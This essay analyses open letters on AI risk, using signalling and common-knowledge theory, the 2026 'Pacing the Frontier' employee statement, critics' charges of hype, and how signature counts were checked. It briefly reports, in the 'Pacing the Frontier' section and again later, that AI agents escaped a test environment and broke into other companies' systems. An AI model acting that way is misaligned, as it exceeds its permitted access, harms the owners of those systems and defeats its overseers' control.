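A worker with reassuring evidence knows that her signature affects the outcome only if the government is exactly one name short of acting, so she estimates the chance of danger in that case. One more honest signature, from someone with alarming evidence, would bring that chance to at least 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Each piece of evidence shifts the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so replacing that alarming evidence with her reassuring evidence divides the odds by 1.5 twice, or by 2.25. The odds are then at least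 1 to 2.25, a chance of about 31%. That is still above her 20% threshold, so she signs. Her colleagues reason the same way and sign whatever they have seen, so the government learns no more from 100,000 names than from 100.

In this version, with *θ* as the accuracy of each person's evidence and *g* and *w* as the probabilities at which the government and the workers want action, the count can be informative only if

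$$\left(\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^2 \geq \frac{g/(1-g)}{w/(1-w)}$$

With *g* at 50% and *w* at 20%, the right-hand side is 4, so the evidence must be right at least two thirds of the time. If the two sides disagreed less, with the government acting at 40% and the workers at 30%, an accuracy of about 56% could be enough. Workers could also share their evidence before signing, which Battaglini considers in the form of social media. If five workers each had evidence that was right 60% of the time, pooling it and following the majority would make them right about 68% of the time. One signature for the group could therefore be informative even when five separate ones could not.

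Few real signers think about the one case in which their name would change a government's decision. Many probably sign because they agree with the statement, and if so, even weak evidence from each signer adds up. Battaglini's result is more useful as a warning about lists whose signers would have signed whatever they knew.

Under both models, insiders' signatures are more informative than the public's, because insiders see unreleased systems and so have better evidence. But Lohmann and Battaglini treat each person's information as independent, and insiders' information overlaps. A thousand employees of four companies have watched many of the same AI systems and read about the same incidents, so their signatures might represent only a few dozen independent observations.

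### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement by employees of frontier AI companies, has the fullest recent list of this kind. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. One copy of the page gives the number of signers as 1,171.

The employees say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. They argue that society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But they say that "intense competitive pressure" discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to set the pace for the whole field. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance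 tools" needed to set that pace.

The signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this was one of the letter's main strengths, along with the choice of "pace" over "pause". People who wanted the option of slowing down could sign even if they thought it was too early to use it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, that "they don't want a pause".

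The people at the top of the list work for companies that compete fiercely. They include Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark from Anthropic, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen from OpenAI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, is listed first. He explained his signature in the terms of Chwe's theory, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He added that he would like the companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

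Bloomberg was first to report that the letter was circulating, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative (The Standard, *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*). Signers had to confirm their employer with a company email address or proof of employment; the organisers suggested a photograph of a staff badge. Anonymous signers went through the same check (虎嗅网, *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制*, 2026).

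A copy of the list saved on the first evening by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 entries, of which 267, nearly a quarter, are anonymous. Allowing anonymous signatures is useful if people are waiting for others to sign, because an anonymous signer takes less risk but still adds to the number that a hesitant colleague wants to see. The anonymous entries also suggest that some employees thought it risky to put their names even to a statement that their chief executive had signed or their company would soon endorse. However, readers have to trust the organisers about those 267 people.

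The list grew modestly after publication. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August, 190 more than on the first evening. About 86% of those signers had joined by the end of the first day. This pattern fits better with organisers having gathered most of their support before the release than with employees mostly waiting to see public names, which should have produced more late signatures.

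Unusually, this list allows a rough estimate of the share of staff who signed. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared the number of signers on the evening of 28 July with staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

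These shares are approximate. The Google signers include people outside DeepMind, such as cloud staff, so DeepMind's share is probably lower than 1.9%. 虎嗅网 put Anthropic's share at about one in four, which would imply a workforce of little more than 2,000, well under half the LinkedIn figure. Trask's estimate is the better one to use because he at least shows his denominator.

About 4% of staff across the three companies had signed. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote after signing that he was glad "this is consensus across labs", but a 4% share doesn't establish consensus. The other 96% may include people who disagreed, didn't see the letter, or were afraid to sign. The share was much higher among senior researchers, as thezvi pointed out. The list made it common knowledge that each company has a substantial group of worried people, including some near the top.

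It is less clear how much lab executives learned from the list. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, and Hassabis had proposed a US-led international body in mid-July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters the day after the release that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. For these executives, the list probably recorded an understanding they had already reached.

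Their employees and people outside the companies could learn more from the letter. An engineer at Meta could discover that the company's chief scientist had signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked talk of AI doom in the Wall Street Journal. Outsiders who followed the subject closely were also surprised. thezvi became more hopeful, partly because the letter showed that such a text could attract so much support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, published revised probabilities for how the world would handle advanced AI, attributing the changes largely to that day's news but also to other events of the previous two months.

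Whether the list will inform the US government depends on how officials discount it. The leader in Lohmann's model would expect safety researchers at Anthropic to sign and would look for signers with more reason not to. The list has some, including Zhao and several OpenAI employees who give their job as pretraining, the stage at which a company builds a model's basic abilities. It also includes recruiters and salespeople, who have less private evidence about automated research.

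A reader who sometimes talks to policymakers commented under thezvi's post that such letters are also useful because officials know they cannot judge what is important, and a credible public signal gives them cover to act. If so, a list of signatures might help a minister even if she learns nothing new from it, because she can cite it when asked why she acted. Another reader doubted that employees could influence Washington, and contrasted this letter with the one OpenAI staff sent their board in 2023 to bring Altman back. But those employees were threatening to quit, so the board had to consider the risk of losing them as well as their opinion.

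### A shared worry without a shared plan

People can coordinate only on something they understand in the same way, and wording that rival executives will sign may be too vague for that. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, made this complaint in a clause-by-clause review of *Pacing the Frontier*. He suspected that readers would take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean current problems, such as models breaking out of test environments, while many signers would mean the possibility that AI replaces humanity. thezvi, who quotes the review, agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approved, because plainer language would have attracted fewer signatures.

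If every signer of a statement believes either A or B, the list of names makes that common knowledge, but it doesn't show the signers how many of the others believe A. Signers' comments on *Pacing the Frontier* vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, did not favour stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. An executive who saw all three names would know that these people wanted the option to slow down, but not when any of them would use it.

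The problem is worse for the two shorter statements, on extinction and on superintelligence. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, Scott Alexander replied to such complaints that the details can follow. Dean Ball's example gives this some support. He had objected to the superintelligence statement, but by July 2026 he was working at OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan how to carry one out would be negligent. The signers had asked for a plan without claiming to have one, and Ball found that request specific enough to sign.

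Every company might keep racing even if their shared worry is common knowledge. Whether they do depends on what each company would do if it were sure its rival would slow down. The numbers below show how much a company values each outcome in two hypothetical situations.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down (both situations) | 4 | 0 |
| Company races, first situation | 3 | 2 |
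| Company races, second situation | 5 | 2 |

In the first situation, an assurance game, a company prefers to slow down if its rival does. It will do so once it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow down, so a public list that raised its estimate from 50% to 70% could change its behaviour. In the second, a prisoner's dilemma, the company does better by racing whatever its rival does, because winning alone is worth more than a shared slowdown. Confidence in the rival's good intentions therefore doesn't change its choice.

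Axios called the industry's position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but its description fits both situations: everyone gains from slowing down together, and anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. The record since 2023 is also inconclusive. The heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement and went on competing. They may have done so because each would have raced regardless of what the others did, or because a rival's signature on a statement about extinction was little evidence of whether that rival would ever slow down.

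The request in *Pacing the Frontier* makes sense in both situations. An assurance game requires confidence in rivals, and tools for checking what they are doing would raise it. Enforcement could make racing alone less attractive, and if it lowered the value of doing so from 5 to 3, the second situation would become the first. Experts told Nolan that the companies want the government involved for a similar reason. No company can credibly slow down by itself, and they want a neutral party to verify that everyone is following the same rules. The list of signatures could not be a coordination mechanism, so the signers used it to ask for one. They left open what would trigger a slowdown and who would enforce it.

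Rivals can also agree to sign a specific demand. In June 2026 Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, signed a letter asking Congress to require screening of sales of synthetic materials that could be used to make biological weapons (Fortune, 2026). Such a rule would fall mainly on the sellers of those materials and would give none of the three companies an advantage over the others. A precise rule for slowing down AI would affect the leading company and its pursuers very differently, so companies are likely to avoid the details.

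The list also leaves out some people whose cooperation would matter. thezvi noticed that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. The leading Chinese developers are not among the signatories' main employers either, and Axios reported that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to them. If Anthropic would slow down only when every serious competitor did, reassurance about Google and OpenAI would not be enough.

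Researchers could test whether signatures work as a signal more directly than by counting names. They could anonymously survey employees at each company before the next statement and again a few weeks after its publication, asking whether they would support a coordinated slowdown and what share of their colleagues they think would. If the list works as a signal, employees' estimates of their colleagues' support should move closer to the true figure, while their own support stays roughly the same. If employees also became more willing to speak or act, the organisers would have good evidence that common knowledge had been missing.

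## Signatures as publicity at little cost

Rival chief executives may have found the extinction statement easy to sign because it required nothing of their companies and got them into the news. Critics made this charge on the day the statement came out. Two months earlier, other critics had accused the organisers of the pause letter of advertising the systems they were warning about.

### Warnings that flatter the technology

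Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that the pause letter repeatedly raised speculative dangers and ignored related harms that were already happening. The letter warned of AI-generated propaganda, but Kapoor and Narayanan replied that distributing disinformation is much harder than writing it. They worried more about people trusting wrong answers from AI, and noted that the news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. In response to the letter's question about automating all jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without paying them, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic material out of ChatGPT.

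They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it attacks. They thought this helped AI companies by making them look like the creators of "otherworldly tools". Companies could also use fear of disinformation as an excuse for secrecy, as OpenAI had already done when it withheld details of GPT-4.

A professor who signs in good faith and has nothing to sell can still make a company's product sound more powerful than it is, so the signers' honesty doesn't answer Kapoor and Narayanan. Their claim that the letter exaggerated AI's abilities is less convincing now. They objected to its description of AI as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and three years later OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

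The letter cited 12 pieces of research, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Its listed authors distanced themselves from the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, and had proposed some of them first. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas and drew attention away from exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. They wanted laws forcing companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also doubted that academics were neutral, calling them "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley".

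Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported criticism from three of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, and from a fourth researcher, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut. Mitchell said the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor. The institute had cited work by Dori-Hacohen, who took existential threats seriously but had argued that present-day AI could already worsen them by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war.

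Max Tegmark replied that citing researchers implies only that they support the sentence in question. That is normal in academic writing, but many readers of a campaign letter will take a cited expert for a supporter. The institute did something similar in 2025. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development* reported that it published its statement alongside comments from AI industry figures who had not signed it.

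Tegmark also told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks deserve attention, and Dan Hendrycks later said much the same about the extinction statement. The AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training* quotes Sarah Myers West, one of the critics who feared that hypothetical risks would distract from enforcing the law now. Regulators do have limited time, but both camps wanted outside scrutiny of the same few companies and legal responsibility for the harm those companies cause.

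### Executives who warn about their own products

The complaint against the extinction statement was more personal, because the heads of leading AI companies had signed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted a March remark by its columnist Brian Merchant about people in Sam Altman's position: "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". An essayist in Undark reasoned that a technology able to end humanity must sound very important. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected that the campaign was linked to executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then got a say when the laws were written.

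Critics were also suspicious that the statement didn't demand a pause. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the journalist Natasha Lomas's observation that a pause would have risked freezing OpenAI's lead. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, had complained that the earlier letter would give OpenAI's competitors time to catch up. So critics saw a commercial motive in both asking for a pause and not asking for one. The two charges are compatible because different people signed. Musk, who was reportedly backing a competitor to ChatGPT, signed the earlier letter, which would have held OpenAI back, while Altman signed the later statement, which would not have. Tegmark called the suspicion about Musk "hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Even if Musk's motives were commercial, he was one of more than a thousand early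 signers.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) proposed a test of the executives' sincerity. If the executives believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. The executives hadn't done this, so the paper concluded that most signers probably thought the danger was some way off, in which case more urgent harms should come first. It also warned that the regulations the executives favoured would strengthen their position.

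An executive who signed but kept the company's data centres open could still be sincere. If rivals would take over the work, closing the data centres might remove a relatively careful developer and leave the danger in place. But Lazar and colleagues were right that signing required no sacrifice.

### When a signature carries information

The economist Michael Spence explained why sacrifice matters in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some workers produce goods worth 2 and others goods worth 1, and employers can't tell them apart. A year of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers only 0.5, because they find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everybody else. The more productive workers enrol because they spend 0.75 to gain 1. The others don't, because they would have to spend 1.5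 for the same gain. Employers can then use the diploma to identify the more productive workers, even if the course taught them nothing. If employers required only half a year, everyone would enrol and the diploma would no longer help employers tell them apart.

A signature might seem as uninformative as the half-year course, but cost is only half the problem. Suppose signing costs *c* in time, ridicule or trouble at work, and brings a private gain *b*, such as press attention, whatever the signer believes. Someone who means it also values helping the cause by an amount *v*. Insincere people sign if *b* is greater than *c*. Sincere people sign if *v* + *b* is greater than *c*, so a signature shows that

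$$v > c - b$$

If the private gain from signing exceeds the cost, a signature is not evidence of sincerity, because even someone who didn't care about the risk would sign. Otherwise, it shows that the signer cares at least enough to make up the difference.

| Signer | Private gain | Cost | What the signature shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public using a web form | Almost none | A minute | Genuine but possibly very weak agreement |
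| Professor | Some attention | Possible ridicule | Some conviction, if ridicule outweighs attention |
| Chief executive | Publicity and influence over new rules | Little, if the text asks nothing of the company | Possibly nothing |
| Employee criticising an employer's race | Almost none | Possibly a career | Strong conviction |

On these assumptions, a web form signature from an unknown member of the public is better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's signature, because the unknown signer gains almost nothing by pretending to agree.

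How much a professor risks by signing depends on when they sign. The Center for AI Safety wrote that worries about severe risks are hard to voice. It had an interest in making its signers look brave, but other evidence supports the claim. In *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, campaigners list the reasons safety researchers gave for declining to sign a text they agreed with, and one was not wanting the public exposure. Each respectable name makes signing easier for the next person, so the 200th professor on a list has probably shown less conviction than the first.

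People disagree about whether employees who sign face professional consequences. Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that someone at a leading company would have signed the superintelligence statement but feared such consequences. In the comments, a person who appeared to work at OpenAI said that signers there would not suffer, and knew of no pushback against colleagues who had signed an earlier petition for an AI safety bill. Both may be right, because employees decide whether to sign based on the consequences they expect. Signing despite fear can therefore show strong conviction even if the fear proves mistaken.

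### Which way the executives' interests run

Statements that cost nothing can also be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how similar in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose an adviser knows how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A minister wants the strictness of regulation to match the danger, while the adviser wants it stricter by an amount *d*. The adviser can't credibly report the exact number, because the minister would expect exaggeration. A vaguer message can still be believable. The largest number of levels that the adviser can honestly distinguish is the largest whole number *N* for which

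$$2N(N-1)d < 1$$

If *d* is 0.02, the adviser can distinguish five levels of danger. If *d* is 0.1, the adviser can say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If *d* is 0.25 or more, the minister learns nothing from the adviser.

Signing or not signing is a message of this kind with two options. A professor who wants roughly what the government wants can therefore inform it without giving anything up. How convincing a chief executive's signature is depends on the direction of their bias. An executive who profits from sounding dangerous will sign too readily, so their signature is less convincing than that of one who fears regulation and is reluctant to sign.

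The Obsolete Newsletter looked at technology executives' public statements in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The journalist who writes it reasoned that if fear sold products, the biggest companies should have been spreading it. Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology company who explicitly described AI as an extinction risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In February 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but in November 2023 he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 blog post about the future of AI didn't mention extinction.

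A reader commented that this record also fits someone who used fear to win support for a young company and stopped once fear got in the way of profit. The journalist largely agreed that this might have happened at least once. But Daniel Kokotajlo remembers colleagues at OpenAI saying, "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across the board), because an angry public might not let them build it. These colleagues don't seem to have thought fear was the best way to promote their work.

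The suspicion has persisted despite these changes in tone. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely took the post for either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing. A general warning about AI might impress investors, but admitting that the company itself has no plan would be strange marketing.

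Fear therefore seems to be a poor way for established companies to sell their products, though it may have helped younger ones attract money, recruits and lawmakers' attention. The executives' signatures on the extinction statement are still weak evidence that they believed it, because they gave up nothing by signing, even if the publicity was worth very little to them.

### A prohibition without a price

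The heads of AI companies had much more to lose by signing the superintelligence statement, which called for a ban, than by signing the extinction statement. Tegmark says he personally invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign it, and none did, although three had signed the extinction statement. Critics would predict this of people who sign only when they risk nothing, but executives who fear extinction would also decline if they thought a ban would fail or make things worse.

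Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, made the strongest case that a ban on superintelligence would make things worse. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Shapira hosted, he first argued that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition might cover a system that solves open problems in mathematics and speeds up science without endangering anybody. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence is safe. Ball argued that they can't find this out by speculation, so somebody would have to build at least large parts of it in a controlled setting. Under a ban, only an approved group could do so, and that group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a cartel of governments. The Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes him calling this "the worst possible way to build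 superintelligence".

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi, who signed the statement, reports that Ball also said any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". This sharpens the charge that signatures are easy to give. The statement may be easy to sign because it leaves out whatever would make signing hard.

Tegmark answered that no law needs to define superintelligence. A regulator could set safety standards and require companies to show that they meet them, as drug makers already must. Ball replied that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system instead of a ban. He seems right, and the difference affects what a signature means. One signer can imagine something like drug approval and another a worldwide halt, and neither has accepted the burdens of the other's version. In the terms used above, vague wording lowers *c*, so each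 name is evidence of less commitment.

Tegmark's other reply was that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Kokotajlo, who also signed, agreed that the statement was not a detailed policy and that much work remained. These are fair defences of publishing the statement, but they don't show that its signers would accept the eventual law.

Critics who object that signing takes little effort can also overlook later harms. thezvi refused to sign the pause letter but was glad at the time that it existed, and now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He writes that for years opponents used it "as a club with which to browbeat or mock" anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause.

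### What signers do next

Some critics of online petitions fear that people sign instead of doing something harder, which they call "slacktivism". Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested this with field and laboratory experiments in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014). They first invited people to support a cause for free, either publicly or privately, for instance by joining a Facebook group, accepting a poppy or signing a petition. They then asked for money or volunteer work. Those who had shown their support publicly were less likely to help than those who had done so privately.

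Kristofferson and colleagues explained the result by two motives, the desire to look good to others and the desire to act consistently with one's own values. A public gesture can satisfy the first motive and leave less reason to do more. A private gesture doesn't impress anyone else, but people may conclude from it that they care about the cause and should act accordingly. *Slackers unite* (2013) reported that the researchers advised charities to make token support more private or to remind supporters of the values they share with the cause.

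This comparison is between public and private support, so it doesn't show that signers do less than they would have if nobody had asked them to sign. *Analyzing the "Sleeping Giants" Activism Model in Brazil* (2021) cites other research in which small online acts increased later civic participation. In a survey in *Bowling Online* (2026), 125 respondents had felt moved to act by something online in the past year. Of these, 49.6% said they had given money, but only 14.4% said they had attended a rally or protest. These figures are self-reported, and many of the donors might have donated anyway.

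Organisers of AI statements publish names because researchers and executives need to see who else is worried, but the experiments suggest that publishing them may reduce what the signers do afterwards. The risk is probably smaller for members of the public who signed the superintelligence statement, since being one of 134,015 names does little to impress others. Prominent signers are very visible, but journalists and colleagues also ask them to defend their position, which the people who accepted a poppy did not have to do. The Future of Life Institute could test the effect by offering a random half of new signers a private listing and then asking everyone for the same small donation.

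### A list for the other side

Signing also takes little effort for people who disagree with the warnings. On 18 July 2023 BCS, the British Computer Society, published an open letter meant to "counter 'A.I. doom'", with more than 1,370 signatures. Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*, reported that the signers were mostly based in Britain and included company founders, chief executives and academics. They said that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. BCS had already dismissed the pause letter as unrealistic and helpful to "bad actors".

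BCS's list of 1,370 names was almost four times as long as the extinction statement's launch list, but less than a twentieth as long as the pause letter's. Neither comparison shows what experts think. If a tenth of a million technology workers feared extinction and another tenth thought the fear absurd, organisers on each side would have 100,000 people to approach, and both could publish a list as long as BCS's within weeks. A long list can disprove the claim that nobody serious holds a view. Once both sides have one, readers need to know how many people each organiser asked, or see a survey that puts the same question to a random sample, to judge how common each view is.

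Critics could easily extend the charge of self-interest to the BCS letter. Its signers wanted Britain to "lead the way" in setting professional standards for AI jobs, and the society's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, called for "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI. BCS is a professional body for people who work in computing, so it would plausibly gain from such a system. That possible gain is no reason to think Parmar insincere, and a critic who accepts this should be equally careful with the professors who signed the extinction statement.

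## How many people signed and how the names were checked

The Future of Life Institute's website shows a single total for each of its letters, and the Center for AI Safety's list has no total at all, so the history of the counts has to come from news reports, newsletters and archived web pages. Their figures often measure different things, because some include every name entered in a form and others include only the names that the organisers had checked and displayed.

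### Submitted and displayed names on the pause letter

Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the pause letter by the night of Tuesday 28 March 2023. By Friday, Reuters put the number at more than 1,800, but that same day Akhil (2023) wrote in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that over 30,000 people had signed.

Both Friday figures can be right, because the institute had stopped adding new names to the public list. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell quotes a notice the institute posted when the list had just over 1,100 names, saying it was "still collecting signatures but pausing their appearance" until its checks caught up. Reuters was presumably counting displayed names and the newsletter submitted ones, a difference of about 28,000. Checking those extra names at one minute each would take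 467 hours, or nearly twelve 40-hour weeks.

The FAQs that the Future of Life Institute published that day mention over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Together, these groups outnumber Reuters' total unless most of the professors also ran companies, so the institute was probably counting names it had not yet displayed. The institute later updated the FAQs, so the figures may not date from 31 March. Either way, 1,800 was not the total number of people who had filled in the form by then.

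The highest figure comes from Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote that the letter gained over 50,000 signatures in fewer than two months but gave no source. A year after the letter was published, Aguirre (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *The Pause Letter*, said that more than 30,000 individuals had signed. A copy of the institute's page saved by Longterm Wiki on 23 February 2026 shows 33,705 signatures.

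Most likely, people submitted about 50,000 names and roughly a third failed the checks. An open form attracts pranksters, people who sign twice and people who never click the emailed confirmation link. The institute's notice also shows that it kept submitted names separate from displayed ones in the first week. However, the institute does not seem to have explained the later gap, and Struckman and Kupiec may have repeated a rough estimate.

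On 3 August 2026 the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter showed 31,810 signatures, compared with 33,705 in February. The lower figure also appears in an old version of the institute's index, *FLI Open Letters*. That version must predate June 2025 because it omits a letter the institute published that month. The total is unlikely to have risen by about 1,900 and then fallen back to exactly the same number. The website probably sometimes displays an old stored number, in which case 33,705 is closer to the true total. The two figures differ by only 6%.

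### How Sam Altman came to "sign" the pause letter

The institute paused the public list because its first method of collecting names had failed. Anyone with the link could enter any name, and names appeared before anybody had checked them. Staff deleted the false ones as they noticed them.

Before the press embargo ended, Sam Altman and Bill Gates were both near the top. Altman's name was especially startling, since it meant that the head of OpenAI was apparently calling on his own company to stop training its next model. Gorrell asked the institute about it, and Anthony Aguirre replied that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". After the embargo ended, Altman's name appeared again. The rapper Ja Rule joined him the next day. Other false entries named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, whose entry misspelled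 "People's Republic of China". The institute deleted LeCun's name quickly, but he had already heard about it. (Altman and Gates did sign the extinction statement two months later.)

In its FAQs, the institute blamed the false signatures on the early leak. The leak explains why pranksters arrived so soon, but a leaked link produces false signatures only if the form publishes names unchecked. The leak also doesn't explain how Altman's name came back after the institute had tightened its checks.

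The institute added that it had improved its process and that all signatories "on top of the list" were genuine, an assurance that did not cover the thousands of names further down. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI, had signed, and Max Tegmark vouched for the signatures of Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. On 30 March, Fortune (2023) reported that nobody from OpenAI had signed but cautioned that vetting was continuing.

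The Future of Life Institute now describes two levels of checking. Every published name goes through an email check and filters for spam and duplicates, and then a member of the institute's data vetting team reviews it. The institute labels a signature "verified" only if it has also had direct contact with the signer or has a link to a public declaration in which the signer says they signed.

It is unclear when these rules took effect. The Future of Life Institute (2016) has the same description beside the signatures on a much older letter, so the text is evidently standard across the website. The description therefore can't show which checks the institute made on the names it collected in March 2023.

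The checks also catch different kinds of error:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | Invented addresses, and real addresses whose owners never signed | A new address that somebody opened in another person's name |
| Duplicate filter | The same address or the same entry twice | One person using two addresses and two spellings |
| Staff review | Xi Jinping | An invented person with an ordinary name and job |
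| Direct contact or public declaration | Nearly all false names | Little, but it takes too long for tens of thousands of people |

The institute could estimate how many false names remain without contacting everyone. If it wrote to 300 randomly chosen signers and all 300 confirmed that they had signed, it could be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the list was false, or fewer than about 320 of the 31,810 names. The institute would have to decide how to count people who didn't reply, but even a rough result would be better evidence than a description of its filters.

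The known false names made up less than 1% of the 1,100 on the list that week, but they damaged trust in the list because readers look first at the famous names. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it".

### Checking before publishing

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature on the extinction statement by email or personal contact before adding the name to its list, rather than after. No false signature as prominent as Altman's seems to have come to light. Checking was also much easier because the Center launched the statement with only a few hundred names.

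The Center's method meant that genuine signers had to wait to be listed. After the launch, one supporter complained that the Center had published no new names since at least the day before the announcement. He had persuaded people to sign, and they were annoyed not to see themselves on the list. He also thought the delay undermined the purpose of the statement, because few academics will ever work with Geoffrey Hinton, but many would find it useful to know which colleagues at their own university had signed. Somebody helping the Center replied that it had added names since the launch and that a team was checking the rest as quickly as it could.

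A small petition can avoid both problems. The organisers of a 2020 petition asking the New York Times not to reveal a blogger's real name read every submission themselves and updated the list about once an hour. During the pause letter's troubles, one of them suggested that checking the emails of prominent signers would delay their names by 6 to 48 hours. That delay would have been worthwhile to keep Altman off the list, but reading every entry by hand would not have worked for 30,000 people in three days.

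DailyAI put the extinction statement's list at 350 names when it was released. The list grew afterward, but it is hard to say by how much. In October 2024, around 265 names filled about the first two fifths of the Center for AI Safety's list. If the later entries were about as long, a rough estimate for the whole list is more than 600 names. By November 2026 the page had become the center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, whose description mentions "a historic coalition of experts" but gives no number.

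Confirming that someone signed also doesn't confirm the list's description of them. The Center tags a director of marketing science at Meta as an AI scientist, and two signers have no tag, so a reliable count of the AI scientists who signed requires checking the tags by hand. The list is also cumulative, so the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died in April 2024, was still on it that October.

### Two totals for one statement

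On 22 October 2025, the day the superintelligence statement came out, The Nation Thailand reported more than 800 signers and Fortune (2025) more than 1,000. Both counted only notable signers. The public could also sign through an open form, so by 6:10 that evening the Future of Life Institute was advertising over 15,000 signatures.

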